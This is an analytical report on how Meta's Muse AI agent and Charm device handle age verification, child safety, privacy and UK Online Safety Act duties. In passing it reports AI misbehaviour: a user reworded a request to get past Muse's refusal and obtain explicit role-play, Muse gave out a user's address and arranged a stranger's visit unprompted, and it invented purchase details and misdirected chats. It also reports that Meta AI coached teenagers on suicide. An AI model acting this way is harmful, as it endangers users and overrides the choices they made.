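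An adult who fails the selfie check can upload an identity document instead, and the settlement requires Meta to offer a clear way to appeal. So a high pass mark mostly means that more young adults have to show identification, which is hard on those who don't have any.

### The reported flaw

The day after the settlement, Baller Alert's *Meta Age Verification Flaw Threatens $18 Billion Deal*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, argued that age checks were a weak point in the whole agreement. The article describes the ordinary error rate of these checks, which can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child, rather than a newly discovered bug. Alexis Ingber, a communications professor at Syracuse University, said the promised protections all relied on accurate and unbiased age checks, and that these technologies had largely failed so far.

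The criticism is fair, although whether the check "failed" depends on its aim. A check that passes 10% of 17-year-olds would be a large improvement on a date-of-birth box, which passes anyone who enters an adult's date of birth. It would be a poor result if the states expected to stop every teenager, but they agreed to the ceilings and so accepted that some will get through.

Parents can loosen the restrictions, so Gonzalez Rogers asked what would stop an older sibling from posing as one. Nicklas Akers, representing California, replied that there was "some fluidity, very intentionally", and that nobody planned to demand a birth certificate or identification from parents. A teenager could therefore escape the time limit without passing an age check if someone else posed as their parent.

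Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has also had discouraging results. Eight months after the ban, AFP reported that teenagers' use had climbed back almost to its earlier level, helped by VPNs. Age checks can meet every accuracy target in a test and still lose most of their benefit if teenagers bypass them.

### The privacy objections

EFF mainly objects that an agreement about children requires Meta to assess everyone's age. Adults go through age assurance but gain no new privacy protections or extra control over their accounts. Meta treats those who refuse as teenagers.

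Age inference spares people from uploading a passport, so the Massachusetts Attorney General could promise that the settlement's system would not require government identification. But it works by monitoring what people do, and closer monitoring makes it more accurate. EFF thinks the states should have pushed Meta to collect less data about its users, and says the agreement does the opposite. EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington, says the settlement lets Meta keep collecting the behavioural data it uses to hold people's attention.

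Under the agreement, Meta may keep data it collects solely for an age check only until it has established the person's age, and must then queue the data for deletion. EFF objects that the deletion need only happen within a "reasonable period", which the agreement doesn't define. Meta can also keep some information about the checks to detect cheating, and must delete it within 90 days of no longer needing it.

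Document checks carry the more familiar risk of a data breach. In October 2025 a breach at an outside company may have exposed the identity documents of 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service. Discord postponed worldwide age checks in February 2026 after users protested.

In a statement to Fortune (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, another Washington group, welcomed the new controls for families but warned that the settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

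Age checks can be designed to reveal less about the user. France uses a "double-blind" system for pornography sites, in which a trusted third party checks the visitor's age. The site receives only confirmation that the visitor is old enough, and the third party doesn't find out which site the visitor wants to see. This system would suit a document or selfie check at sign-up, but it can't replace age inference, which depends on Meta knowing a great deal about a particular account.

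### Meta's case for checks by app stores

Meta would prefer Apple and Google to check users' ages. Davis, Meta's head of global safety, set out the argument in June 2026 in *Why Social Media Bans Alone Can’t Solve the Age Verification Dilemma*. Many teenagers have no government identification, and sending documents to every app separately makes a leak more likely, especially at small companies with weak security. Apple and Google already collect a child's age when a parent sets up the phone and ask parents to approve purchases. Davis wants them to check age once and pass the result to every app, with parents approving each download.

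Davis counts Texas, Utah, Louisiana, Alabama and California among the US states that have enacted some version of the idea. Match Group, X, Snap and Pinterest support it. According to polls that Davis cites, 85% of American parents do too.

The privacy argument is good, because it is better for two companies to hold proof of age than two hundred. Age checks by app stores would also suit Meta, since its competitors would take on the expense of checking and much of the blame for mistakes. But an app store only controls downloads, so it couldn't stop a teenager from using Muse's website in a browser. A child using a parent's phone would also be treated as being the parent's age.

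The settlement partly combines the two approaches by requiring Meta to take account of age signals from Apple's and Google's systems while also running its own checks.

### Meta AI's rules for teenagers

Meta AI is open to teenagers, so Meta has also needed rules about what the chatbot may say to them. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

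Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates apps and films for families, published the results of its own tests of Meta AI later that month. Its testers used accounts registered to teenagers. In some conversations the chatbot coached them on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and in one it planned a joint suicide. Common Sense rated the risk unacceptable and said nobody under 18 should use the product.

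Meta then said it was training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with them. It also restricted which AI characters teenagers could talk to. These characters are chatbots with invented personalities, many created by users. The Common Sense tests came before these changes, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

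In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block their children's one-to-one chats with all AI characters or only particular ones, and see the broad topics their children discussed with Meta's AI. Parents would not be able to switch off Meta AI itself. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

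The suspension applied to anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth and to self-declared adults whom Meta's age inference system classified as teenagers. A 15-year-old who had claimed to be 25 and posted nothing that suggested their real age could keep talking to the characters without any of the new protections.

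## Child-safety criticism of Muse, September to December 2026

Muse has drawn child-safety criticism even though it is closed to under-18s. Much of it concerns Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to the agent, which Mark Zuckerberg revealed at Meta's Connect event in California on 23 September 2026. The next day, The White Hatter, a Canadian group that teaches schools and families about online safety, published a guide for parents, *Meta's New AI "Muse Charm"* (2026). The group asked what happens when young people carry an AI companion everywhere instead of opening one on a phone, and raised concerns about privacy, emotional attachment and whether children are ready for such a device.

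TechRadar published a stronger warning on 13 November, *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* The article argues that Muse looks more like a customisable toy than a productivity assistant for adults, which is how Meta presents it. It objects to combining a cuddly design with always-on microphones and recording of the surroundings. AI experts and children's digital safety campaigners told TechRadar that Muse and the Charm create severe risks for children and teenagers.

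Six days later Tsiao (2026), in *Do You Trust AI Agents, Like Dots and Muse?*, compared Muse to a child's favourite plush toy. Tsiao wrote for Plugged In, a review site for parents run by the American Christian group Focus on the Family, but worried mainly about how readily people of any age would trust a cute agent with their data.

Other critics of Muse have focused on privacy rather than children. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta Releases Uber-Creepy AI Chatbot as Its Platforms Crumble*, put Muse and child abuse in one headline, but the abuse was in AI-generated videos on Facebook, and the complaint about Muse was how much it learns about its users. Montana's attorney general has opened an investigation of Muse with other American states, also over privacy. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into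 Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

### Muse Charm

Meta opened orders for the Charm on 1 December and launched it in the United States two days later at $299. According to a MacRumors report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Muse Charm*, it has a small touchscreen that shows the user's Muse character, but people control it mainly by voice. The user presses a button on the side and asks a question or gives Muse a task. TechRadar likened the device to a Tamagotchi, the digital pet on a key ring that children looked after in the 1990s.

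The Charm works without a phone. Meta advertises a 5G connection and up to 24 hours of battery life on its product page, and says the device can take notes in meetings and offer suggestions. It certainly has a microphone. The White Hatter's description of companions that can "see, hear, remember, and respond" implies a camera too, though Meta promotes the Charm mostly for speech and note-taking.

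*Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the button includes a fingerprint reader. This could stop a child from using a parent's Charm, unless the parent has also registered the child's finger, but Meta can't use it to determine anyone's age.

Meta describes the agent on the Charm as "the same Muse", so the age limit of 18 should apply to whoever uses the device. But people can buy the Charm as a gift, and it went on sale three weeks before Christmas. A parent could give one to a 12-year-old and set it up with an adult's account, and no age check at sign-up would catch this.

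### Tests of AI toys

Much of the evidence about these worries comes from children's toys. The most useful study, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026), examined the talking toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13. They asked the toys prepared questions and played with them freely, then judged the answers by the organisation's own standards for children's content.

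They rated 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children. The unsuitable material included self-harm, drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play, although all three toys had safeguards. Common Sense Media advised against AI toys for children aged 5 and under, and urged caution for children up to age 12.

The 27% figure is probably higher than the share of bad answers a child who mostly asks for stories would hear, because testers have to bring up sensitive subjects to find out how a toy handles them. Common Sense Media contrasts the figure with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. But this compares a share of responses with a share of parents. Even if only 0.2% of a toy's answers were bad, most families who used it for a few months would come across one. A better reason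 to doubt the 4% is that another 33% of the parents didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

The study also provides little evidence about how children react, because researchers did the testing. They could identify features that seem designed to create attachment, such as remembering past conversations and using the child's name, but could not measure whether a child became attached.

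### A cute character on an adult product

Muse's standard mascot, Jolly, is smiling and fuzzy. Tsiao thought it looked like a squat version of the boy hero of the cartoon *Adventure Time*, dressed in sheepskin pyjamas. Users can change their agent's name, look and voice. TechRadar's experts plausibly expect these features to attract children whatever the stated age limit, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Muse's download figures do not show the ages of the people who downloaded it.

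AI toys offer a partial precedent. Common Sense Media found that some toys labelled 13+ were cuddly and colourful, and that their advertisements showed children aged 3 to 8, so the companies were clearly marketing to children younger than the label allowed. Meta's page for the Charm, by contrast, shows the device taking meeting notes, finding a cheaper flight to Rome and reminding its owner about a friend's 30th birthday.

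Cute characters also appeal to adults. A few weeks after Muse came out, OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which include a fuzzy heart in sunglasses and a cloud in a beret. Both companies want access to people's email and bank accounts, and both chose harmless-looking characters. Tsiao's explanation, that such characters make adults more trusting, is at least as plausible as the idea that they are meant to attract children.

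Meta's answer to this argument is essentially the 18+ label. The label doesn't make Jolly less appealing to a 10-year-old, but that appeal matters much less if the age check works. If children can get in by typing a false date of birth, a character that makes more of them want to try is a problem. Ofcom also asks the services it regulates to consider whether their design appeals to children, whoever it was meant for.

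### Memory and attachment

Muse remembers personal details and can start a conversation, and Meta advertises the Charm as a Muse that "remembers what matters to you". Common Sense Media regards similar features in toys as bonding mechanisms. In its poll, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child, and 56% specifically did not.

Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* explains why attachment to an AI character might be harmful. Children already form one-sided bonds with characters in films and television, which psychologists call parasocial attachment. An AI character can reply, and it nearly always agrees. Brookings worries that a child who gets used to this will find other children harder to deal with, since a classmate may refuse to share or want to play something else. The AI character could also disappear overnight if the company closed.

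Muse's age limit could itself have that effect. Suppose a lonely 14-year-old signs up with a false date of birth and talks to Muse every day for four months. If Meta then works out the user's age and closes the account, it will be enforcing its rule correctly, but the child will lose the agent and everything it remembered. This is a reason to catch underage users at sign-up, not to leave their accounts open.

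The toy research applies only loosely to Muse. Common Sense Media is most concerned about children of 5 and under, who can't reliably tell an AI from a person, whereas someone who lies about their age to use Muse is more likely to be a teenager. Evidence about teenagers comes from chatbots, including Meta AI, whose companion characters Common Sense Media rated unsafe for under-18s. Meta designed Muse for errands such as reminders, which are unlikely to make users emotionally attached to it, although a teenager may also use it for conversation.

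Muse's memory and unprompted-message controls help people who want some distance from the agent, but a child who has become attached to it has little reason to use them.

American senators from both parties have proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. Its effect on Muse would depend on whether a personal assistant with a name, a face and a memory counts as a companion.

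### Sexual role-play

WIRED reported in October that Muse would hold sexual conversations with adults. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) described a test by Vanniall, an adult performer, who posed as a fan and asked Muse to play Vanniall at a convention. She wanted to know whether it would discourage a fan who ignored her boundaries, as a real fan had done.

At first, Muse agreed to a friendly meeting but refused to portray a real woman who never said no. Vanniall then suggested that it research her professional work and decide what she would consent to, and it refused that too. But it agreed to create a "fictional" character identical to her. The role-play became sexually explicit, and the character accepted every advance.

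Everyone involved in the test was an adult, and Muse might respond differently to a user who mentioned homework or a 15th birthday. But the test shows that a simple change of wording can bypass a safeguard in the conversation. Meta would be unwise to rely on such safeguards to make up for a weak age check, because a teenager using an adult's account would get the version of Muse built for adults.

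### Children near an adult's device

An age limit applies to the account holder, so it does not protect a child who is in the room when the device is used. If a father presses the button on his Charm and dictates a shopping list while his daughter tells her brother about a row at school, the microphone may pick up the children's conversation too. If he takes notes with it at a parents' evening, it may record a teacher discussing other people's children.

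Users press a button to activate the Charm, which is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's complaint about always-on microphones, made three weeks before the device went on sale. But note-taking means recording for long stretches, and a button doesn't guarantee that recording stops promptly. Brookings cites tests of four AI toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in which one device kept recording for 10 seconds after the user stopped speaking and another recorded all the time. Similar tests of the Charm would resolve much of this dispute.

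Muse can also learn about people who never speak near it. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*, reports that a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption is supposed to keep a message between the people in the conversation, but Muse knew about this one, and the sister was presumably never asked. Muse could just as easily learn about a message from a user's 12-year-old daughter.

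Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, writes that Muse's memory can hold information about a user's friends, family and contacts. Muse can infer such information from unlikely sources. Tangermann recounts that when Emma Roth of The Verge connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts, Muse used the delivery address on an order to work out which state she was visiting her family in. A parent's inbox would give it far more about a child, including their school's name, the dates of medical appointments and the evenings when swimming club finishes late.

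This criticism is based on things Muse has done to adults. Meta's promise to keep Muse's data out of its advertising systems and the option to opt out of model training may indirectly benefit a child whose parent uses Muse. But the parent decides whether to opt out, and may not have considered the child.

Hutchinson reports that the UK Parliament was about to ban smart glasses and other wearables that can record from its premises. The wording would seem to cover a Charm that a visitor brought from America, although the measure isn't aimed at Muse or at protecting children.

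### Email and payments in a child's hands

A chatbot's bad advice harms a child only if the child follows it, but Muse can act on a bad idea itself. An early incident shows how this might go wrong. Matt Robb, an American user, asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace sale. It negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a collection, but he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, based this account on screenshots that Robb posted.

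Meta said it was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one Robb had already given. For a child, the second possibility is arguably worse, because better software wouldn't fix it. A 13-year-old selling a games console might let Muse arrange the sale without expecting a stranger to come to the house.

Meta's main protection is the approval request. This compares well with a shopping app that lets users buy things in two taps with a saved card. But the request relies on the judgement of whoever sees it, and even adults can start approving requests by reflex, as Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios.

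The amount of harm also depends on whose account the child is using. A teenager who signs up alone may have only a school email address and a debit card with £30 on it. A 9-year-old who picks up a parent's unlocked phone could have access to the family's savings, the parent's work email and every password stored for Muse's use. Stricter checks at sign-up would keep out the teenager but make no difference to the 9-year-old, who could do much more damage. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN before each payment would help more.

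No report seems to describe a child spending money or sending messages through Muse. Critics infer the risk from what the agent can do and from one adult's bad experience. The inference takes few steps, since Muse already has the necessary access and its safeguards depend on the user being a competent adult.

### Staff reports and the missing case

Meta employees have raised concerns about Muse doing things nobody asked for. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal company posts, reported that Muse had got into encrypted messages, invented information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed meant for somebody else. Staff feared that it was mixing up users' accounts. In one case it inserted two bank balances into a chat about fishing weather and tides.

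*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called these incidents isolated. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring for a product this large, because a fault affecting one in 100,000 of 10 million users would reach 100 people. None of the reported incidents appears to have involved a minor.

No documented case of a child using Muse seems to have come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that children aren't using it, because Muse was only three months old in the United States and had been in Britain for less than two weeks. The known mishaps came out because adults posted screenshots or complained to colleagues, whereas a teenager who had used a false date of birth to get in would have reason to keep quiet. A count of the Muse accounts Meta has closed because their users were underage would be much better evidence, though it would still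 miss the underage users Meta hadn't caught.

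## The UK launch and age checks in the app, on muse.ai and in WhatsApp

Meta announced the British launch on 24 November 2026 in a post called *Introducing Muse in the UK: A Personal AI Agent You Control*. Two reports from that day, KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) and the one by Faisal, describe Muse as available to "anyone aged 18 and over". The identical wording probably comes from Meta. Meta does not appear to have published how it enforces this limit in the phone apps, on muse.ai or in WhatsApp. Muse may not use the checks that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook Dating.

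### What Meta launched in Britain

Muse had already launched in other countries, including Mexico and Australia. For Britain, Meta added local partners, including Sainsbury's, Argos, Ocado Retail, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet. Users can link their existing accounts with some of these partners so that Muse can repeat the weekly shop or find a booking. With others, Muse navigates the public website.

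Shruti Dube, Meta's UK country director, described Muse as an agent that people "control and that gets things done on their behalf". Several of Meta's suggested uses are for families, such as sorting out the school calendar or keeping a weekly planner. An adult who uses Muse this way may well leave it open on a kitchen tablet, where the children can use it too.

The BBC's technology editor tried Muse for a week before the launch and found it "helpful but awkward". According to KBY Technologies' summary of the test, the editor connected a personal email account, a calendar and phone messages, with some discomfort, but no work accounts. Muse found train tickets but couldn't book them through the editor's usual, cheaper app. It also wrote embarrassing replies to messages and sometimes got stuck in a loop of "okay" and "thank you".

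Muse asked the editor for permission before every action, which was reassuring but annoying. Users can reduce these requests by giving it more freedom in the settings.

### The app

New users who choose the app download it from Apple's or Google's store, which gives every app an age rating. Apple's ratings run from 4+ to 18+, and Google uses the European PEGI labels in Britain. Both depend on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, mainly about the app's content, and are separate from the minimum age in a company's terms. Banking apps, for example, are often rated 4+ because they contain nothing unsuitable for small children, although they are not meant for children that young.

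A store rating keeps children out mainly through parental controls. If a parent has limited a child's phone to apps rated 13+, the phone won't install one rated 18+. Without such limits, the rating may not stop a child from installing the app.

The phone can also supply information about age. In 2025 Apple introduced a tool with iOS 26, its iPhone software, that lets an app request the user's age range, such as 13 to 15, rather than a date of birth. The user or a parent controls whether the phone shares the range. Google has a similar tool for Android. A range that a parent entered is better evidence than a teenager's own claim.

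Apple's tool can't be Muse's only age check unless Meta turns some iPhone owners away. iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026) reported in September that the app worked on iOS 18 or later, but phones still running iOS 18 don't have the tool.

The user also needs an account. If Muse accepts an ordinary Meta account, having one doesn't show that the user is an adult. In March 2026, Meta's terms for these accounts set the minimum age at 13 and let parents create accounts for children aged 10 to 12. A child whose parent created the account has 30 days after turning 13 to start managing it.

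An account created by a parent may be more useful for age checks than one a teenager opened alone, because an adult has already told Meta that the owner is a child. Meta could refuse that child access to Muse without asking for more information. For everyone else, a date of birth typed in by the user is only self-declared, no matter when they entered it.

### The payment card

TechCrunch reported that sign-up in the United States required a payment card, even for free use. If Britain has the same requirement, every new user there has to provide a card, which could be evidence of age.

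It isn't clear whether Meta asks UK users for a card at the beginning. The BBC found that Muse was free up to a point, after which subscriptions start. In the US, PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* put the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. With an allowance that large, a teenager could probably use Muse for months without reaching a paywall.

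The value of a card as evidence depends on its type:

| Card | Usual minimum age in the UK | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 18 | The cardholder is an adult |
| Debit card | 11 at several large banks | The cardholder has a bank account |
| Children's prepaid card | About 6 | Very little about age |

The first digits of a card number identify the issuer and usually the type of card, so Meta could check age by accepting only credit cards. But many British adults don't have a credit card, and Meta would have to offer them another method. If it accepts debit cards too, the requirement may discourage fraud and make it easier to sell subscriptions, but it won't distinguish a 16-year-old from an adult. Even a credit card is evidence only of the cardholder's age, and a family may have one card saved on several devices.

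Stripe's Link wallet, which KBY Technologies calls Onelink, doesn't solve this problem, because any minimum age it sets can affect only people who use it. In Britain Muse also supports Shop Pay at some shops, and Meta says PayPal is coming. Someone who wants Muse to read email and fill in forms may never need any of them.

### The website

App store controls don't cover muse.ai, so a parent who has blocked the app on a child's phone would have to block the website separately. Apple's age-range tool is for apps, so Meta can't count on getting a user's age range from a browser.

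Meta can apply the same standard to app and web users if it records the result of the age check in their Muse accounts. But if the app relies on the phone to supply an age, the website needs a different check.

The site does restrict access to Muse by country. In September, when Muse was available only in the United States, Kannan (2026), writing for a Malaysian technology site, tried to log in with a Malaysian email address and immediately received a message that the service was not available there. This shows that muse.ai can turn people away at login, but it doesn't show how the site treats people under 18.

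Logging in with an email address proves only that the user can get into that mailbox, which a 12-year-old can do as easily as anyone else.

### WhatsApp

WhatsApp lowered its minimum age in the UK from 16 to 13 in April 2024. People aged 13 to 17 can therefore have a legitimate WhatsApp account but are too young for Muse. An adults-only agent inside WhatsApp needs other evidence of age, because the account provides none.

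WhatsApp ties each account to a phone number and sends a code to confirm that the user controls the number. In Britain, a parent often pays for a child's phone contract, so even the name on the bill may not identify the person using the phone.

Meta also has less data for inferring a user's age on WhatsApp than on Instagram. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta can't read them, and many users post nothing in public. Muse does have to read the messages sent to it to reply, but a new user hasn't sent any yet.

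Meta's original announcement presents the app and WhatsApp as two places to talk to the same agent. Meta therefore has to connect the WhatsApp chat to the right Muse account, perhaps through the phone number. If people have to create that account in the app or on the website first, Meta could check their age there and wouldn't need to do it again. If they can start by messaging Muse on WhatsApp, Meta needs a separate age check there.

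Suppose the app required an identity document, muse.ai asked for a date of birth, and WhatsApp asked for nothing beyond an existing account. If all three led to the same agent, the identity check would inconvenience adults who chose the app and do little to keep teenagers out of Muse.

The evidence for each route in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Route | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
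| App | Muse is available on iPhone and Android | Adults only; the iPhone app needs iOS 18 or later | Whether Muse asks for a date of birth or uses the phone's age information |
| muse.ai | Muse is available through a browser | Adults only; the site refused a login from Malaysia in September | Whether web users meet the same checks as app users |
| WhatsApp | Muse is available in a chat; WhatsApp itself accepts users from 13 | Adults only | How Meta ties the chat to a Muse account and whether it checks age again |

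The card requirement is missing from the table because TechCrunch's report concerned American sign-up in general, and its use in Britain is unconfirmed.

### If Meta discovers an underage user

Meta can move a 15-year-old on Instagram into a teen account. Muse has no version for teenagers, so Meta would have to suspend or close a 15-year-old's Muse account, or ask for proof of age.

Closing a Muse account is more complicated than closing a chatbot account. Suppose a 16-year-old has asked Muse to watch the price of a train ticket and has linked an email account and a shop. Meta would need to stop the task, disconnect the linked accounts and delete the stored passwords. Meta couldn't take back an email Muse had already sent, and closing the account wouldn't cancel a ticket Muse had already bought.

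Immediate deletion would also be harsh on adults whom Meta had wrongly identified as children, because they could lose files, passwords and work in progress. It would be better to suspend the agent first, so that it can't act, and keep the data briefly while the user appeals. Meta could then restore an adult's account, or delete a child's data after giving the child a chance to save any schoolwork.

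Meta may get its best evidence of a user's age while they are setting Muse up. When PYMNTS tried Muse on three basic errands, much of the difficulty was in setup, including connecting apps one by one. Each of those apps may hold information about the user's age. People can connect Instagram, for example, and an account registered to a 15-year-old would be an obvious reason to question the user's age.

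If Meta searched users' virtual machines for school timetables and birthday messages, it might identify more children, but it would also be examining the private files of every adult who uses Muse. Checking only the registered age of a connected Instagram account would be much less intrusive.

### A child using an adult's device

When a child picks up a device on which an adult is already signed in, the adult's precautions matter more than any check at sign-up. Those precautions differ between the app, muse.ai and WhatsApp.

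iPhone owners can lock an individual app so that it opens only with a face scan, fingerprint or passcode. Apple added this feature in iOS 18, so every iPhone that meets Muse's September requirement should have it. WhatsApp lets people lock individual chats in a similar way. On a shared computer, the simplest protection is to give each family member a separate login, or to sign out of muse.ai after using it.

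A lock on the app doesn't protect a parent who also leaves Muse open in WhatsApp or a browser, so parents need to secure Muse everywhere they use it. This may be easier if they use it in only one place.

Muse's settings can limit what a 9-year-old could do with the agent on a parent's phone. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, which regulate data protection and competition, recommend that people starting with an AI agent consider its most limited mode and connect only the accounts it needs. KBY Technologies suggests not connecting banking or work email. This advice is meant to protect adults from an agent's mistakes, but following it also gives a child less access.

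The BBC editor's complaint about constant permission requests suggests that many people will loosen the settings after a few days. If a parent does so, Muse may carry out a child's request without asking for permission first.

Some purchases are checked again on delivery. If a child used a parent's Muse to add wine to a supermarket order, the driver should check that whoever answers the door is old enough to buy it. Shoppers in Britain can also normally cancel an online order for goods within 14 days of receiving them, with exceptions such as fresh food, but there is no similar remedy if the child uses Muse to message the parent's employer.

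### Rival agents

Anthropic's terms set the same minimum age of 18 for Claude, its assistant, which can also work in a browser and carry out tasks. At the end of 2025, the company said it asked people to confirm they were at least 18 when they opened an account, looked for signs in conversations that a user was younger, and closed the accounts of those it confirmed were under 18. Because users declared their own age at the first step, the limit relied heavily on what they later revealed.

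OpenAI's terms let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18. In January 2026 OpenAI said that an adult whom its age inference had wrongly placed in the restricted version for minors could prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. (These rules are for ChatGPT and may not apply to Dots, OpenAI's closer rival to Muse.)

| Product | Minimum age | Known checks |
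|---|---|---|
| Muse | 18 | Not published |
| Claude | 18 | Self-declaration, then signs of age in conversations |
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Age inference, with a selfie or document for adults who dispute the result |

OpenAI can act on weaker evidence of a user's age than Meta or Anthropic can, because an adult it mistakes for a teenager keeps a working account. Muse and Claude have no teenage version, so an adult misjudged by Meta or Anthropic could lose access entirely.

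## How UK law applies to Muse since its launch

The Online Safety Act has no category for AI agents, so whether and how it applies to Muse depends on what Muse does. One feature can bring the whole service within the Act, but the resulting duties mostly concern the content that passes through that feature.

Ofcom does not appear to have published a view on Muse. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) names three regulators that issued statements when Muse launched, and Ofcom is not among them. But Ofcom's general explanations of the Act cover several things Muse does.

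| What Muse does | Does the Act probably apply? | Ofcom's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Not on its own | Private chat alone is outside the Act |
| Searching several websites | Yes, as a search service | AI tools that do this are search services |
| Sharing between Muse users | Only if Muse has such a feature | Group chats and shared chatbots count |
| Sexual text | No | Only pictures, video and audio count |
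| Sexual pictures, video or audio | Yes, if Muse can produce them | Highly effective age checks are compulsory |
| Private chat inside WhatsApp | WhatsApp yes, the chat with Muse probably not | None on Muse |

### Private chat

Muse, like any other chatbot, would not come within the Act because of a private exchange in which it answers without searching, such as helping a user word an email to a landlord. Ofcom applied similar reasoning to pictures in its work on Grok. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom as saying that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet "are not generally in scope".

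The Act regulates services rather than conversations, so if web search makes Muse a search service, the question about the landlord also takes place on a regulated service. But a search service's duties concern what people find in or through search results, and a user-to-user service's duties concern what users generate. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that user-generated content does not include the output of a chatbot the provider controls. A teenager's private conversation with Muse about self-harm could therefore fall outside the safety duties even if the Act covers Muse as a whole.

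### Web search and browsing

If the Act applies to Muse, the most likely reason is web search. Ofcom treats chatbots that search more than one website on a user's behalf as regulated, and Muse would be doing this if it compared the price of a waterproof jacket at three shops.

The case that the Act covers Muse looks stronger than the case against, though no court has decided the point. The Act treats whichever company controls a search engine's operations as its provider, and those operations include generating the response to a user's request. Meta controls how Muse generates its responses, even when the links come from Google. Meta could argue that Muse uses search engines but isn't one. On that view, if Muse types "waterproof jacket" into Google and reads the results, Google has done the searching, just as it would for a person. Winston Taylor treats the question as open because it is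 unclear whether an AI tool that relies on someone else's search engine has enough control over it.

A very literal reading would cover too much. Muse can look through a user's inbox and calendar to find a dentist's appointment, which is arguably a search of two databases, but Parliament can hardly have meant to regulate that in the same way as Google. Any sensible reading would still clearly cover searching the public web.

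Some of Muse's browsing doesn't count as searching more than one website or database. Searching only the Marks & Spencer website is like using the shop's own search box, and Shopify's catalogue might count as a single database even though it lists products from many shops. This probably doesn't help Meta, because the Act classifies services by what they enable people to do, and Muse can search several sites even when it uses only one.

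The resulting duties would be fairly narrow. They would apply if Muse showed a 15-year-old pages that promote extreme dieting, but would not obviously cover Muse buying diet pills, remembering the child's weight or sending a reminder the next morning. The Act also does not require search services to check ages, though it requires some user-to-user services to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from the most harmful legal content.

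### Sharing with other users

Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine that other users' agents cannot enter, which makes Muse less likely to count as a user-to-user service. Meta does not appear to have announced a public feed or a library of users' agents, but adding either of these, or a group chat, would make Muse a user-to-user service. Such a change is plausible, since Winston Taylor mentions that Meta once made some users' conversations with Meta AI public.

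The argument that Muse already qualifies because it sends messages is weak. Some people who receive a dinner invitation written by Muse will also be Muse users, but they read the invitation in Gmail, not in Muse, and the Act exempts email services anyway. The argument would be much stronger if two people's agents could settle the date of the dinner directly on Meta's system.

Muse reportedly sent some chats to the wrong people. Under the Act, the first user need not have intended to share anything, but the service must have a function that makes sharing possible. A fault that mixes up accounts hardly seems to be such a function. Data protection law deals with that kind of mistake more directly.

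Muse also writes content on services that the Act certainly covers. If a British user lets it negotiate on Facebook Marketplace, the messages count as that user's content, and the duties for them fall on Facebook as the service. Writing those messages, even in full, does not by itself make Muse a user-to-user service.

### Sexual content

The sexual role-play that WIRED reported would not trigger the Act's pornography rules if it was all in writing. The rules might apply if Muse spoke the same role-play aloud, because audio can count as pornography under the Act. People can choose their agent's voice, and the Muse Charm works mainly by speech.

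Meta's best defence would be that it doesn't publish pornography, and that a user who talks Muse into a sexual performance has bypassed its safeguards. Ofcom's wording leaves limited room for this. A chatbot falls outside the Act only if it "cannot generate pornographic content", which is a test of its capabilities rather than its owner's intentions. Ofcom might treat an occasional failure more leniently than a feature that works every time, but it has not said how it would distinguish the two.

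The pornography rules are much stricter than the rules for search. If they apply to Muse, Meta would need highly effective age checks before anyone could reach pornographic material, however few children used Muse. The government's plan to require age checks for sexually explicit features of general chatbots could also apply to Muse. Whether the plan covers written role-play will depend on the regulations.

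### Muse inside WhatsApp

WhatsApp is a user-to-user service under the Act, which exempts ordinary text messages but not messages sent over the internet. WhatsApp accepts users from the age of 13, so it already has children to protect.

A chat with Muse appears in the same list as chats with friends, which supports treating it as part of WhatsApp. The other view is that nobody else can see it and that Muse isn't a user, because the Act doesn't count a bot that the service's own provider controls. Meta owns both products, so Muse's replies probably aren't user-generated content. (If different companies within Meta's group provide WhatsApp and Muse, a lawyer could have some fun with this, but the result would probably be the same.)

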